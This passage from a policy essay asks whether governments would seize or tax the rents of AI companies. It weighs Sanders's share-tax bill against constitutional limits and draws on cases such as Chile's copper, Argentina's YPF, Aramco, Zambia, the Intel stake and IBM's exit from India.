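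Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the biggest hurdle is whether the shares are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another. Under one test, a general obligation to pay money is a tax, and a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Traders treat listed shares almost like cash, but no court has decided whether they are fungible for this purpose, and shares in a private company are harder to value. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose how to pay, but the government would then get no votes in a company that paid in cash, and Sanders wants it to have them.

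The two professors had not envisioned giving the state a controlling interest, so the bill goes well beyond their article. They still support it, and in August they wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the bill had adopted their framework (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026).

### The rule on direct taxes

Even if courts accept that the charge is a tax, the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but one has $1 trillion of AI shares and the other has $10 billion. To raise $100 billion from them, Congress would have to collect $50 billion from each, a rate of 5 percent in the first and 500 percent in the second. Skadden's *SCOTUS Rejects Constitutional Challenge* (2024) notes that Congress has not enacted such a tax since the Civil War, and these unequal rates help explain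 why.

In *Moore v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property, and indirect taxes as taxes on activities or transactions. Sanders's bill calls its charge an excise on AI activity, which would make it indirect. But the amount depends on the company's shares, not on how much AI activity it carries out. A company with $201 million of AI receipts would owe half its shares, and so would one with $50 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their version would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect.

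The excise label has better precedents than the oyster shells. In 1916 Congress imposed an annual excise on doing business as a corporation, measured by the value of the corporation's stock, and the courts accepted it. But the rate was 50 cents per $1,000, a thousandth of what Sanders proposes. An older, narrower view counts only head taxes and taxes on land as direct taxes. Independence Institute's *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About “Direct” and “Indirect” Taxes* quotes the Supreme Court describing that view in 2012. A court that adopted it would not reject a tax on shares as a direct tax.

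Taxes on income do not have to follow the population rule, but it is unclear whether a gain counts as income before anyone receives it. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned shares in KisanKraft, an Indian company that had kept its profits instead of paying dividends. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for such profits. In *Moore v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the tax because the company itself had received the income. The ruling was narrow and left the wider question open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024). However, four justices joined opinions saying that income must be realized. *Moore* gives S. 4825 little support, since most of the value of Anthropic's shares comes from profits that nobody has earned yet.

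The companies would have strong reason to challenge this in court. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company that failed to hand over its shares would face a penalty of just $1 million on top of the tax.

The tax scholar Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, defends the idea on policy grounds instead. He takes up the economist Dean Baker's argument that a 21 percent corporate tax already makes the government something like a 21 percent partner, since it takes part of the profits and bears part of the losses by letting companies use them to reduce later tax bills. Owning shares also prevents a company from reporting large profits to its investors and none to the tax office. But Avi-Yonah doubts that the plan would raise much money, since AI companies rarely pay dividends. He values it mainly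 as a means of regulation, and would prefer a "golden share" with special control rights. Baker's argument also implies that a government that only wants income could raise the corporate tax rate.

### What foreign owners can claim

International law mainly protects foreign investors, so most owners of an American AI firm could not use it against the US government. In 1938, after Mexico took over American-owned land and oil, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. The phrase has come to mean full market value, paid without undue delay, in a currency the owner can use. Mexico never accepted the formula. In 1942 the American oil companies settled for about $24 million, which left out the oil still in the ground and therefore most of the rent.

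Newly independent countries wanted a weaker rule. UN General Assembly Resolution 1803, adopted in 1962, calls for "appropriate compensation" under both international law and the law of the state taking the property. Each side could interpret "appropriate" to fit its own standard. Since then, governments have signed thousands of investment treaties, most of which promise something close to Hull's formula and let investors take a state to arbitration. Tribunals often value a working company by estimating and discounting its future income, so a state that pays a full award gives back the rent it captured.

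Companies that win compensation from a state may still struggle to collect it. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026) cites a count in which companies won 86 percent of the decided cases involving Argentina at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center. But Argentina still has not paid a 2017 award over the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. A US court has ordered it to pay $390 million, and the fund that holds the claim is looking for Argentine assets to seize. Such delay can preserve part of a state's gain, though it also makes lenders warier.

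### Chile's excess profits

When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, it used a compensation formula designed to leave nothing to pay. A constitutional amendment set compensation at the mines' book value, which excludes most of the value of the ore. It also let the president deduct "excess" profits that the companies had made since 1955. President Allende defined these as annual profits above 10 percent of book value, and put them at $774 million.

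Kennecott's El Teniente mine had a book value of about $319 million. Officials deducted $410 million for its share of the excess profits, and further amounts for items such as revalued assets. By this calculation, Anaconda and Kennecott together owed Chile about $388 million for their three big mines.

The deduction resembles a 100 percent tax on rents, since it left the companies what Allende considered a normal return. But Chile imposed it up to sixteen years late, on profits the companies had earned under the tax laws of the time and mostly sent home. If Chile had announced a 10 percent ceiling in advance, the companies might not have invested at all, because the ceiling made no allowance for risk.

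Kennecott sued in Europe to claim the proceeds of Chilean copper sales, and the US government restricted credit. After the 1973 coup, the military government negotiated because it wanted to borrow abroad again. In 1974 Anaconda accepted about $253 million and Kennecott $68 million, mostly in notes payable over several years. Chile paid $321 million instead of receiving $388 million. It kept the mines and has earned tens of billions of dollars from them, though it would have collected part of that as tax anyway.

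### The bill for YPF

Argentina's seizure of the oil company YPF shows how long compensation can remain unsettled. The government had sold most of the company to private investors in 1993. As reassurance to them, the company's bylaws required the state to offer to buy everyone's shares at a price set by formula if it ever took back control. In 2012 the state took 51 percent from the Spanish company Repsol and made no such offer to the other shareholders. The deputy economy minister, Axel Kicillof, called the requirement a "bear trap". The government publicly complained that Repsol had paid out profits as dividends instead of drilling, so the seizure was at least partly a dispute over who should have the income.

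Repsol demanded $10.5 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Repsol agrees to $5bn Argentina compensation* (2014), and settled for $5 billion in dollar bonds. Under the agreement, according to Repsol (2014), Argentina had to add more bonds if the package's market value was below $4.67 billion, and the debt would remain until Repsol had been paid in full. Repsol soon sold the bonds for $4.997 billion, according to Offshore Energy's *Repsol Completes Argentinian Assets Sale*, a sum that inflation in Argentina could not reduce.

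The other shareholders got nothing. Petersen, which owned about 25 percent of YPF, had borrowed heavily to buy its shares and was paying the interest out of their dividends. When the dividends stopped, it went bankrupt, and a subsidiary of the litigation funder Burford Capital paid €15 million for its legal claim and the right to 70 percent of any judgment. In 2023 a New York court awarded Petersen and the investment fund Eton Park $16.1 billion, nearly half of it interest. The Second Circuit put the award at about 45 percent of Argentina's national budget for 2024. A later order required Argentina to hand over its YPF shares.

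In March 2026 the Second Circuit reversed the judgment by two votes to one. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16 Billion Judgment in Long-Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026) gives two grounds for the decision. The bylaws did not create the kind of mutual contract between shareholders that the claim needed, and even if they had, Argentina's expropriation law ruled out the damages. The claimants could sue in New York because the same court had treated their case as a commercial dispute in 2018, but they lost partly because it arose from an expropriation. Transnational Litigation Blog's *$16 billion judgment against Argentina reversed* finds this combination legally possible but uncomfortable.

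| Claim | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repsol's 51 percent | $5 billion | Paid in 2014 |
| Minority shareholders' US judgment | $16.1 billion plus later interest | Reversed, with a Supreme Court petition pending |
| Burford's claim at ICSID | $14.4 billion plus interest | No tribunal yet |

The two unpaid claims concern the same offer that Argentina never made, so their amounts should not be added together. Burford's side petitioned the US Supreme Court on 30 September, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026), and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The Court accepts about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). Perfil expects the arbitration to take five to ten years.

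If nothing changes, Argentina will have obtained control for less than half of what Repsol asked, plus fourteen years of legal costs. If the claimants had kept their judgment, Argentina would have paid more than $21 billion for 51 percent of the company. Nobody could have known the outcome in 2012, so a finance minister could not have counted on the gain. The case is also a warning to AI companies that hope to protect their owners through their charters. S. 4825 would require these companies to issue the shares whatever their charters say.

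### Which routes leave a gain

The table returns to the $1 trillion firm and assumes that it performs equally well in every case.

| Route | Payment to owners | Gain to the state | What could destroy the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase at the market price | $1 trillion | None | – |
| Seizure at half the market price | $500 billion | $500 billion | Arbitration, retaliation, worse management |
| Tax of half the shares | None | $500 billion | A ruling that it is a taking |
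| Profit tax raised from 25% to 62.5% | None | $500 billion | Hidden profits, later tax cuts |
| Profit tax raised from 25% to 75% | None | $667 billion | The same, and less investment |

A state can profit by seizing property and paying the owners less than it is worth, as Chile probably did, but this depends on weak courts or on owners who would rather settle than fight for decades. In the United States, underpaying would require a constitutional amendment or a major change in how judges interpret the Fifth Amendment.

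A tax paid in shares could leave the government just as large a gain if the courts upheld it. It would reach companies that are still losing money, and it would be harder to reverse than a profit tax, because a later Congress could cut a tax rate much more easily than hand back trillions of dollars in shares. But if the courts ruled it a taking, the government would have to return the shares or pay for them.

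The high profit tax is the best route for a government that only wants money. It is clearly an income tax, so the population rule does not apply. Congress taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent during the Second World War, though it capped a company's total income tax at 80 percent. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also favors taxation for sharing the gains, and treats the public's influence over AI as a separate problem. The rate is difficult to set because, at 75 percent, investors might stop backing new AI firms unless the government refunded part of their losses, as Norway does for oil companies.

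## Would a public fund or minority stake prevent a full takeover or lead to one?

The 5 percent stakes that Sam Altman suggested would leave the AI companies almost entirely in private hands. If voters were content with that share of the gains, few might want the rest, and the stake would be a substitute for seizure. But a stake can also be a first step toward seizure, since it can give officials access to the accounts, some votes and a regular income, and they may then ask for more. Governments have held shares in oil companies, mines and carmakers long enough to provide some evidence on both possibilities.

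### How Saudi Arabia bought Aramco

Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, promoted part-ownership by the state in the late 1960s as an alternative to nationalization. Yamani had first asked for half of Aramco, but in 1972 its American owners offered 20 percent. According to Arab News, the two sides settled on 25 percent, rising to 51. Irwin, in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon*, thought both the companies and oil consumers could accept these terms, under which the state would not reach 51 percent until the early 1980s.

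The schedule lasted about a year. Oil prices quadrupled around the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and Kuwait's parliament refused to approve a similar 25 percent deal. In June 1974 Saudi Arabia announced that it would take 60 percent, backdated to January. By the end of that year the American owners had agreed to sell the rest for $2 billion, less than the kingdom earned from oil in a month, according to Time's *FAISAL AND OIL Driving Toward a New World Order*. The government completed the purchase in 1980, with financial effect from 1976, according to Saudi Aramco's *1980s*.

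Buying all of Aramco would have raised the Saudi state's income per barrel by less than a tenth, because the state was already collecting about $7 a barrel in royalties and taxes while the company netted a little more than 50 cents. Time's *OIL* nevertheless described Aramco's profits as immense and most enticing to the Saudis. Ownership also gave the government the final say over oil production, and holding 25 percent while the neighbors held 60 would have been embarrassing. Governments in the region watched one another's terms closely. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* reports that Yamani's claim to have negotiated a deal four times better than the Shah's led Iran to demand a revision of its own.

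It is hard to say whether Saudi Arabia's first 25 percent stake in Aramco led to the full takeover. Iraq nationalized its main oil company in 1972 and Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976, both without first taking a minority stake. Saudi Arabia would probably have taken over Aramco anyway. Doing it in stages may have made the change gentler, since the American companies received payment, kept buying the oil and went on helping to run the business through the 1980s.

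### Zambia's copper mines

In August 1969 President Kenneth Kaunda asked the two companies that mined Zambia's copper, Anglo American and Roan Selection Trust, to sell the state 51 percent of their mines. He had complained that they paid out most of their profits as dividends and opened hardly any new mines. The companies blamed the lack of new mines on a royalty they had to pay whether or not a mine was profitable.

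The sale took effect in January 1970. Zambia replaced the royalty with taxes that took about 73 percent of profits, and its shares entitled it to 51 percent of the rest. On paper this gave the state 87 percent of the profits, although it also had to pay for the shares, about $290 million in installments. The former owners kept contracts to manage the mines and sell the copper.

Kaunda found that owning a majority of the shares did not give the state control while the old owners still ran the mines. In 1973, with copper prices high again, he paid off the debt early and canceled their management contracts. After copper prices collapsed in 1975, the mines needed money, and the state put in more capital, which raised its share to about 60 percent by the early 1980s. Copper supplied more than half of government revenue in the late 1960s but almost none by 1977. Zambia sold most of the mines between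 1997 and 2000.

So the stake did lead to a fuller takeover, but a growing desire for the income explains little of it. Kaunda wanted the control he thought he had already bought, and later the state had to support a failing business.

### Stakes that did not grow

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose investments pay for the residents' dividend. Alaska has not tried to take over its oil producers since, and in 2014 its voters narrowly kept a law that had cut oil taxes. This is consistent with the idea that sharing the money reduces the demand for seizure. But Alaska would have had to pay full value for the companies, so it never had much to gain from taking them.

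Some governments have also held shares in a company for decades without buying the rest. The German state of Lower Saxony has had about a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen since 1960. Major decisions need more than four fifths of the votes, so the state can already block them and has little reason to buy more. France owned all of Renault after 1945 and now has about 15 percent. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, credit such holdings with limiting the movement of jobs abroad. Even a majority stake can be temporary. The US government took roughly 60 percent of General Motors in the financial crisis and later sold its shares at a loss of about $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

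Three differences seem to matter more than the size of the first stake. Aramco and the Zambian mines belonged to foreigners, whom local voters had no reason to protect. Their governments also wanted a kind of control the original deal did not give them, whereas Lower Saxony had its veto from the start. Finally, oil prices rose soon after the Saudi deal, which made reasonable terms look like a bad deal. A few well-known cases cannot show which difference matters most.

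An American stake in an American AI company would resemble the Volkswagen case in ownership and courts, but it would also resemble Aramco if profits rose far beyond what anyone expected when the two sides agreed on 5 percent.

### Intel

The US government has already tried a minority stake in the AI supply chain. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. According to Intel, the government gets no board seat and no special access to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years. The government also gave up its right to share in profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

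Intel's board does not seem to have felt free to refuse the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns the company not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the shareholder lawsuit over the deal on 10 December 2026.

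The government's percentage stake has fallen since then because it chose not to buy any of the new shares Intel sold in August 2026. But Intel's chief executive called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing the sale, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Being the government apparently gives it some influence over Intel, even though its stake carries no formal say.

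Trump has instead become interested in stakes in other companies. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him boasting in July of a gain of $60 or $70 billion. He was exaggerating, and most of the gain later disappeared. The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June and $24 billion in early November. By December Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that officials told reporters to take the idea seriously. If a profitable stake in one company makes a president want stakes in others, a minority stake can lead to wider government ownership even if it never grows.

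This is still weak evidence that governments will take AI firms for the money. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Most concern supply chains and technologies that the government considers vital to national security. Lutnick defended the Intel deal on security grounds as well as for its return to taxpayers. The deals have also hardly benefited the budget. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that federal budget rules record share purchases as spending but have almost no way to record a rise in the shares' value.

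### A share of chip sales to China

The government's cut of chip sales looks more like an attempt to raise revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for permission to sell them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in an interview that Trump first asked for 50 percent on the more powerful H200 chip, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

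Since January 2026 the government has collected the money through a tariff. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so they count as imports and are subject to the 25 percent tariff, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. The chips are probably routed this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

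Very few H200s had reached China by July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter and has now stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the 25 percent applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million, roughly 0.01 percent of its annual revenue.

### Four ways to share the gains

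Suppose an AI company earns a profit of 100 after ordinary tax in a normal year and 400 in a boom, and pays it all out as dividends. The table compares a windfall tax on half of any profit above 100 with a donated stake, a large voting stake and a fund like the one Anthropic has promised.

| Arrangement | State's income, normal year | State's income, boom | Control | Exposure to losses | Reversibility |
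|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax | 0 | 150 | None | No revenue in bad years | Congress can repeal it |
| Donated 5% stake, no votes | 5 | 20 | None on paper | The shares may lose value | The state can sell |
| 50% stake with votes | 50 | 200 | Often decisive | Half of any fall in value, and pressure to rescue the company | Difficult, because the holding is so large |
| Fund with 5% of the shares, owned by the company | 0, though the fund gets 5 | 0, though the fund gets 20 | None | The fund bears them | Depends on the company's commitments |

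The donated stake would give the treasury little in a boom, when seizure would be most tempting. Private owners would keep 380 of the 400, and the public might feel cheated by a deal that had seemed generous. Stroebel and van Benthem found the same weakness in oil contracts, few of which gave the state a steeply rising share at high prices. A windfall tax would leave the owners 250. For preventing a takeover, the tax is therefore probably better than a small stake, as long as the company can't hide its profits.

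Taxes are also easier to start and stop. Congress can pass a major tax bill with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Congress repealed its 1980 windfall tax on oil in 1988, after prices had fallen. Even a gift of shares would probably need a new law to create a fund and choose an agency to hold them, according to American Action Forum's *AI*.

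### Can an owner also be a regulator?

A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that a company might give away a few percent of its shares as political insurance, because this could cost less than strict regulation or a forced breakup. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that a fund would also protect the companies from competition. That would suit the government, because competition would reduce its income from them.

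The chip deals show how this can happen. The United States had restricted these sales because it feared that China would use the chips militarily, and then allowed some sales for a fee. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government was gambling with national security to raise revenue. Trump may have wanted to allow the sales anyway, so the fee may not have changed the decision.

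Some broader evidence suggests that regulators treat public bodies gently. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. But the agencies that enforced the laws generally did not own these facilities, so the leniency probably came more from the awkwardness of punishing another public body than from a wish to protect an investment.

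The usual reply is to let the state profit from its shares without controlling the company. Kalash would put the shares in an independent fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights. Companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law. These rules would stop officials from using a board seat to favor one developer or influence its models' output. The state would also give up the power to slow AI down through its shares, which is what Sanders wants most from public ownership.

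Even if its shares carried no votes, the government would still have a financial interest in AI companies' profits. Suppose a safety rule costs the companies $10 billion in profit. A government that taxes profits at 25 percent loses $2.5 billion. If it also owns half of the shares, it loses $6.25 billion in total, whether or not the shares carry votes. A 62.5 percent profit tax would produce the same loss. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends broad taxes instead of stakes. Such taxes would help mainly by making the government less dependent on one industry.

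Owning shares makes the cost of regulation more visible. If a new safety law cut AI share prices by 5 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $350 billion on paper, as much as Sanders's office expects it to pay out in a year. A fund could reduce this problem by gradually replacing its AI shares with other investments. Norway's fund holds more than $2 trillion, all of it invested abroad, so its value depends little on how strictly Norway regulates its own oil companies. But a fund that sold its AI shares would give up later gains from AI.

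### Who ends up with the money?

State ownership does not guarantee that the income reaches citizens. In a 2013 study of Brazilian towns that received royalties from offshore oil, the economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels reported that the towns' recorded spending rose a good deal, while public services and household incomes improved little. They concluded that some of the money probably went missing. Jørgen Juel Andersen and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 15 percent of the oil windfalls of autocracies ended up in secret accounts in tax havens. They found no such effect in democracies.

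Alaska's record is better. Its oil fund pays a dividend to nearly every resident, including children, and researchers have found that the dividend reduces poverty without lowering total employment. Norway pays no dividend and spends part of its fund's return through the ordinary budget, so its citizens benefit through public services and lower taxes. Both places had elections and working courts before the oil money arrived, which probably explains these results more than the design of either fund does.

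### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a state living on AI income might stop looking after its people. They start from the "resource curse", the idea that governments with a large income from oil tend to neglect their citizens. A government that depends on taxing wages needs educated, healthy workers and has to listen when they threaten to strike, but living on oil requires only the wells and enough force to guard them. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in schools or to share power.

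On this view, a public fund could make the problem worse. If dividends from AI companies replaced taxes on wages, citizens would receive money from the state instead of supplying it. They might be comfortable, but they could not withhold anything the government needed. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread AI tools widely, so that people remain economically useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the change comes.

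The evidence for the original resource curse is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Michael Ross and others replied that the harm appears mainly after the 1970s, once governments had taken the oil income from foreign companies. If Ross is right, nationalization contributes to the curse, which is a reason to worry about public ownership of AI.

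Norway is the obvious counterexample to the curse, and Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent it. Retired people are another counterexample, because they earn no wages but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. But retired voters live among workers whose taxes and labor the state still needs, and nobody knows how well elections would protect people if almost no one earned wages.

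The argument doesn't depend on who owns the companies, either. A few private owners who no longer needed workers could also neglect them, and a lightly taxed AI industry would leave the government with less to share. Public ownership would at least give voters a legal claim on the income.

Alaska's experience suggests that such a claim can be popular but insecure. In 1999, 83 percent of its voters opposed using the Permanent Fund's earnings for government spending. In 2016, after low oil prices had left a large budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the dividend has to compete with other spending in each annual budget. The payments in Sanders's bill would have to compete in the same way.

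## Do countries without AI firms have a stronger motive?

Resource nationalism has usually targeted foreigners. Most of Anglo-Iranian's profit went to owners who spent it outside Iran and couldn't vote in Iran, so an Iranian politician could promise to take it knowing that almost no one at home would lose money. Governments have also taken over their own citizens' railways and mines, but have usually had to pay for them.

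Most countries are now in Iran's position with AI, because their companies buy it from American or Chinese developers. Suppose a British company automates a job that cost it £100,000 a year and pays a Californian developer £60,000 a year for the AI. If a third of the cost of the job was tax, the British treasury loses about £33,000. It gets back £10,000 from the 25 percent corporation tax on the £40,000 the company saves, but nothing from the £60,000, which the company deducts as a cost. If the job had been in Ohio, the US government could at least have taxed any profit the developer made.

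So an importing country has a stronger motive than the United States to capture AI rents. But Iran had oil in its territory to seize, while a country that only buys AI has no comparable asset. The developer may have sunk no capital there, in which case the obsolescing bargain does not apply.

### A simulation of owners and importers

The computer scientist Leonard Wossnig compared the two positions in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and a foreign sector, and every payment one of them makes is income for another. Half the workers do routine jobs alongside robots, and the other half do cognitive jobs alongside AI. Both kinds of automation increase over time.

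The crucial assumption is that the owner of the AI model can earn rent by charging a markup, whereas competition drives the return on robots and servers toward zero because anyone can buy similar machines. Wossnig assumes, rather than estimates, that this rent equals a quarter of the value produced in the cognitive half of the economy, or about 13 percent of total output. AI developers are currently losing money, so the rent may never appear.

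In the American version, the rent goes to domestic shareholders. Wealth becomes more unequal than in the importing country, with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54 (0 means all households have equal wealth, and 1 means one household has everything). The importer looks more equal only because its richest beneficiaries live abroad. An annual wealth tax of 5 percent lowers the American figure to about the importer's level. Wossnig therefore favors taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains for a country that owns its AI, since the owners live within its tax jurisdiction.

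In the British version, local companies pay the rent abroad as a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits, so corporation tax collects almost nothing from it. The foreign owner then spends the rent on British shares. The table shows what happens under different taxes.

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
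| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

A withholding tax is one that the local customer deducts from a payment before sending it abroad. Like the levy on AI revenue, it is collected where the customer pays, so it reaches income that a British wealth tax cannot.

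The ranking of these taxes holds when Wossnig changes the size of the rent, but the ownership figures depend heavily on the assumption that the foreign owner can spend its British income only on British assets. If it spent everything on British goods instead, it would end up owning none of the capital stock, though British output would be nearly a third lower because less money would go into investment. Developers can also book their income in a low-tax country, which reduces the importer's revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output in a variant with heavier taxes on the rent. If developers respond to the levy by offering less AI, output falls by about a fifth.

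### What an importing state could take

A data center is the only large AI asset many importing countries have on their soil. A government that seized one would get the building, the power connection and the chips, but not lasting use of the model. The developer would normally have encrypted any copy on the machines and could refuse to supply the keys. Even a working copy would soon be out of date, because the updates would come from a laboratory in another country.

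The data center itself may not earn much rent either. Nvidia has already taken its large profit in the price of the chips. If a data center cost $10 billion and earns only a normal return, it is worth about $10 billion, all of it quasi-rent that the government could take only once. In Wossnig's simulation, moving 80 percent of the servers abroad makes no difference to long-run revenue. If computing power were scarce, the site could earn a real rent, but the government could capture that by charging more for the power connection instead of seizing the site.

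A developer's local subsidiary usually contains even less. It may have an office, a sales team and some contracts, and most of its income goes to the parent company. Ireland is a partial exception, because many American technology companies run their European business from there and pay tax on it. But if the Irish government seized one of these subsidiaries, the parent could ask its customers to sign new contracts with a company elsewhere.

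Any rent is in the customers' payments. Suppose customers pay a developer $100, and $75 covers all its costs and a normal return. A 10 percent levy on revenue then takes $10 of the $25 of rent. If the costs are $100 or more, as they are for OpenAI today, there is no rent to take, and the levy will raise prices or add to the developer's losses. A royalty on an expensive oil field has the same weakness. But the state can collect the levy from companies on its own territory without using soldiers.

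Data is harder to value. Developers have already copied most public text, and any one country's share of it is replaceable. A few collections may be worth more because nobody else can supply them, such as the records of a national health service. The state often controls these already and might earn some rent by selling access, though probably only a small part of what its companies pay for AI.

### IBM in India

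India's dispute with IBM in the 1970s shows what can happen when a government wants to own part of a foreign technology supplier. IBM had operated there since 1952. It supplied almost three quarters of the computers installed in India between 1967 and 1972, according to *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987). Most of its machines were second-hand, and IBM reconditioned them in Bombay before leasing or selling them at its standard worldwide prices. Officials complained that IBM sent excessive profits home and charged its Indian subsidiary for research at headquarters that they thought did not benefit India.

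In 1966 and 1968, the Indian government asked IBM to share ownership, but backed down when the company threatened to leave. In 1973 it passed a law limiting most foreign companies to 40 percent of their Indian subsidiaries. Companies with sophisticated technology could keep 74 percent, and those that only exported could keep full ownership. The Indian think tank ORF reports that 881 companies applied to keep more than 40 percent and 150 succeeded. IBM was not one of the 150. According to the news site Scroll.in, the government also wanted lower prices and the right for customers to service their own machines.

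In April 1976 IBM offered to split its Indian business into two companies, keeping 40 percent of one that ran its four data centers and all of another that supplied computers and exported. The Indian government refused. IBM said it could not run an international business without full control of its subsidiaries, and it worried about setting a precedent, since Nigeria and Indonesia were making demands too. Leaving would also lose IBM little money, because India contributed only 0.07 percent of its net income. In December 1977 Prime Minister Morarji Desai confirmed to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1977), that IBM would leave, and the company closed its Indian operations the following May.

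India kept equipment and staff when IBM left. A state company, CMC, bought IBM's spare parts and tools, and 200 former employees set up a firm that bought IBM's computing centers and punched-card factory. Four new Indian companies supplied 77 percent of the computers installed from 1978 to 1980. The models that reached India after IBM left were also newer. They had been on sale in the United States for an average of 2.6 years, compared with 8.3 years for models that arrived between 1967 and 1972.

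Negandhi and Palia count this as a success for India, but IBM's departure can explain only part of it. The average delay had already fallen to 3.7 years between 1973 and 1977, and IBM's share of new installations had dropped to 3 percent before it left. Small computers built from cheap imported components were replacing large ones everywhere, and the market shares are based on the number of machines, regardless of size. India also gave up IBM's investment, its taxes and its training programs, which had produced many of the country's programmers, and nobody has worked out what these would have been worth. In 1984 the government relaxed its import rules, and IBM was soon selling computers to the Indian railways. Business Today reports that IBM's first customer when it returned was CMC.

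India's treasury gained no large new income from any of this, but the country got its own industry, which it could build because other companies would sell it the components. A country today could do something similar with free open-weight models, including those from Chinese developers. In Wossnig's simulation, strong competition from such models almost eliminates foreign ownership of the capital stock, but it also leaves no rent to tax. A government that wants money will therefore not be satisfied with that outcome, though one that wants independence from foreign AI companies may be.

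### What the supplier and its government can do

IBM's machines kept running after the company left, as long as CMC had spare parts, but an AI service delivered over the internet can stop the same day. The developer could cut off a country that seized its assets, and the US government could block further chip sales to it. Hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on the service would then have to switch quickly to another model. A large market such as Europe has more protection than a small one, because a developer would be more reluctant to lose all its customers there.

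Seizing a data center could also lead to arbitration under an investment treaty, though not every foreign owner is covered. The United States has no treaty that lets its investors bring such a claim against Britain, France or Germany, but a company may be able to own the data center through a subsidiary in a country that has one. Many investment treaties leave governments more freedom to tax than to seize, which gives an importing country another reason to prefer a levy.

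Levies provoke retaliation too, as digital services taxes have shown. These taxes apply to the revenue large companies earn in a country from online services such as advertising and marketplaces. Canada passed a 3 percent tax in 2024 that covered revenue back to the start of 2022. Days before the first payments were due on 30 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and on 29 June the Canadian government agreed to drop it. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) presented the decision as support for the talks. Canada formally repealed the tax on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). Canada was then sending about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than the tax could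 raise.

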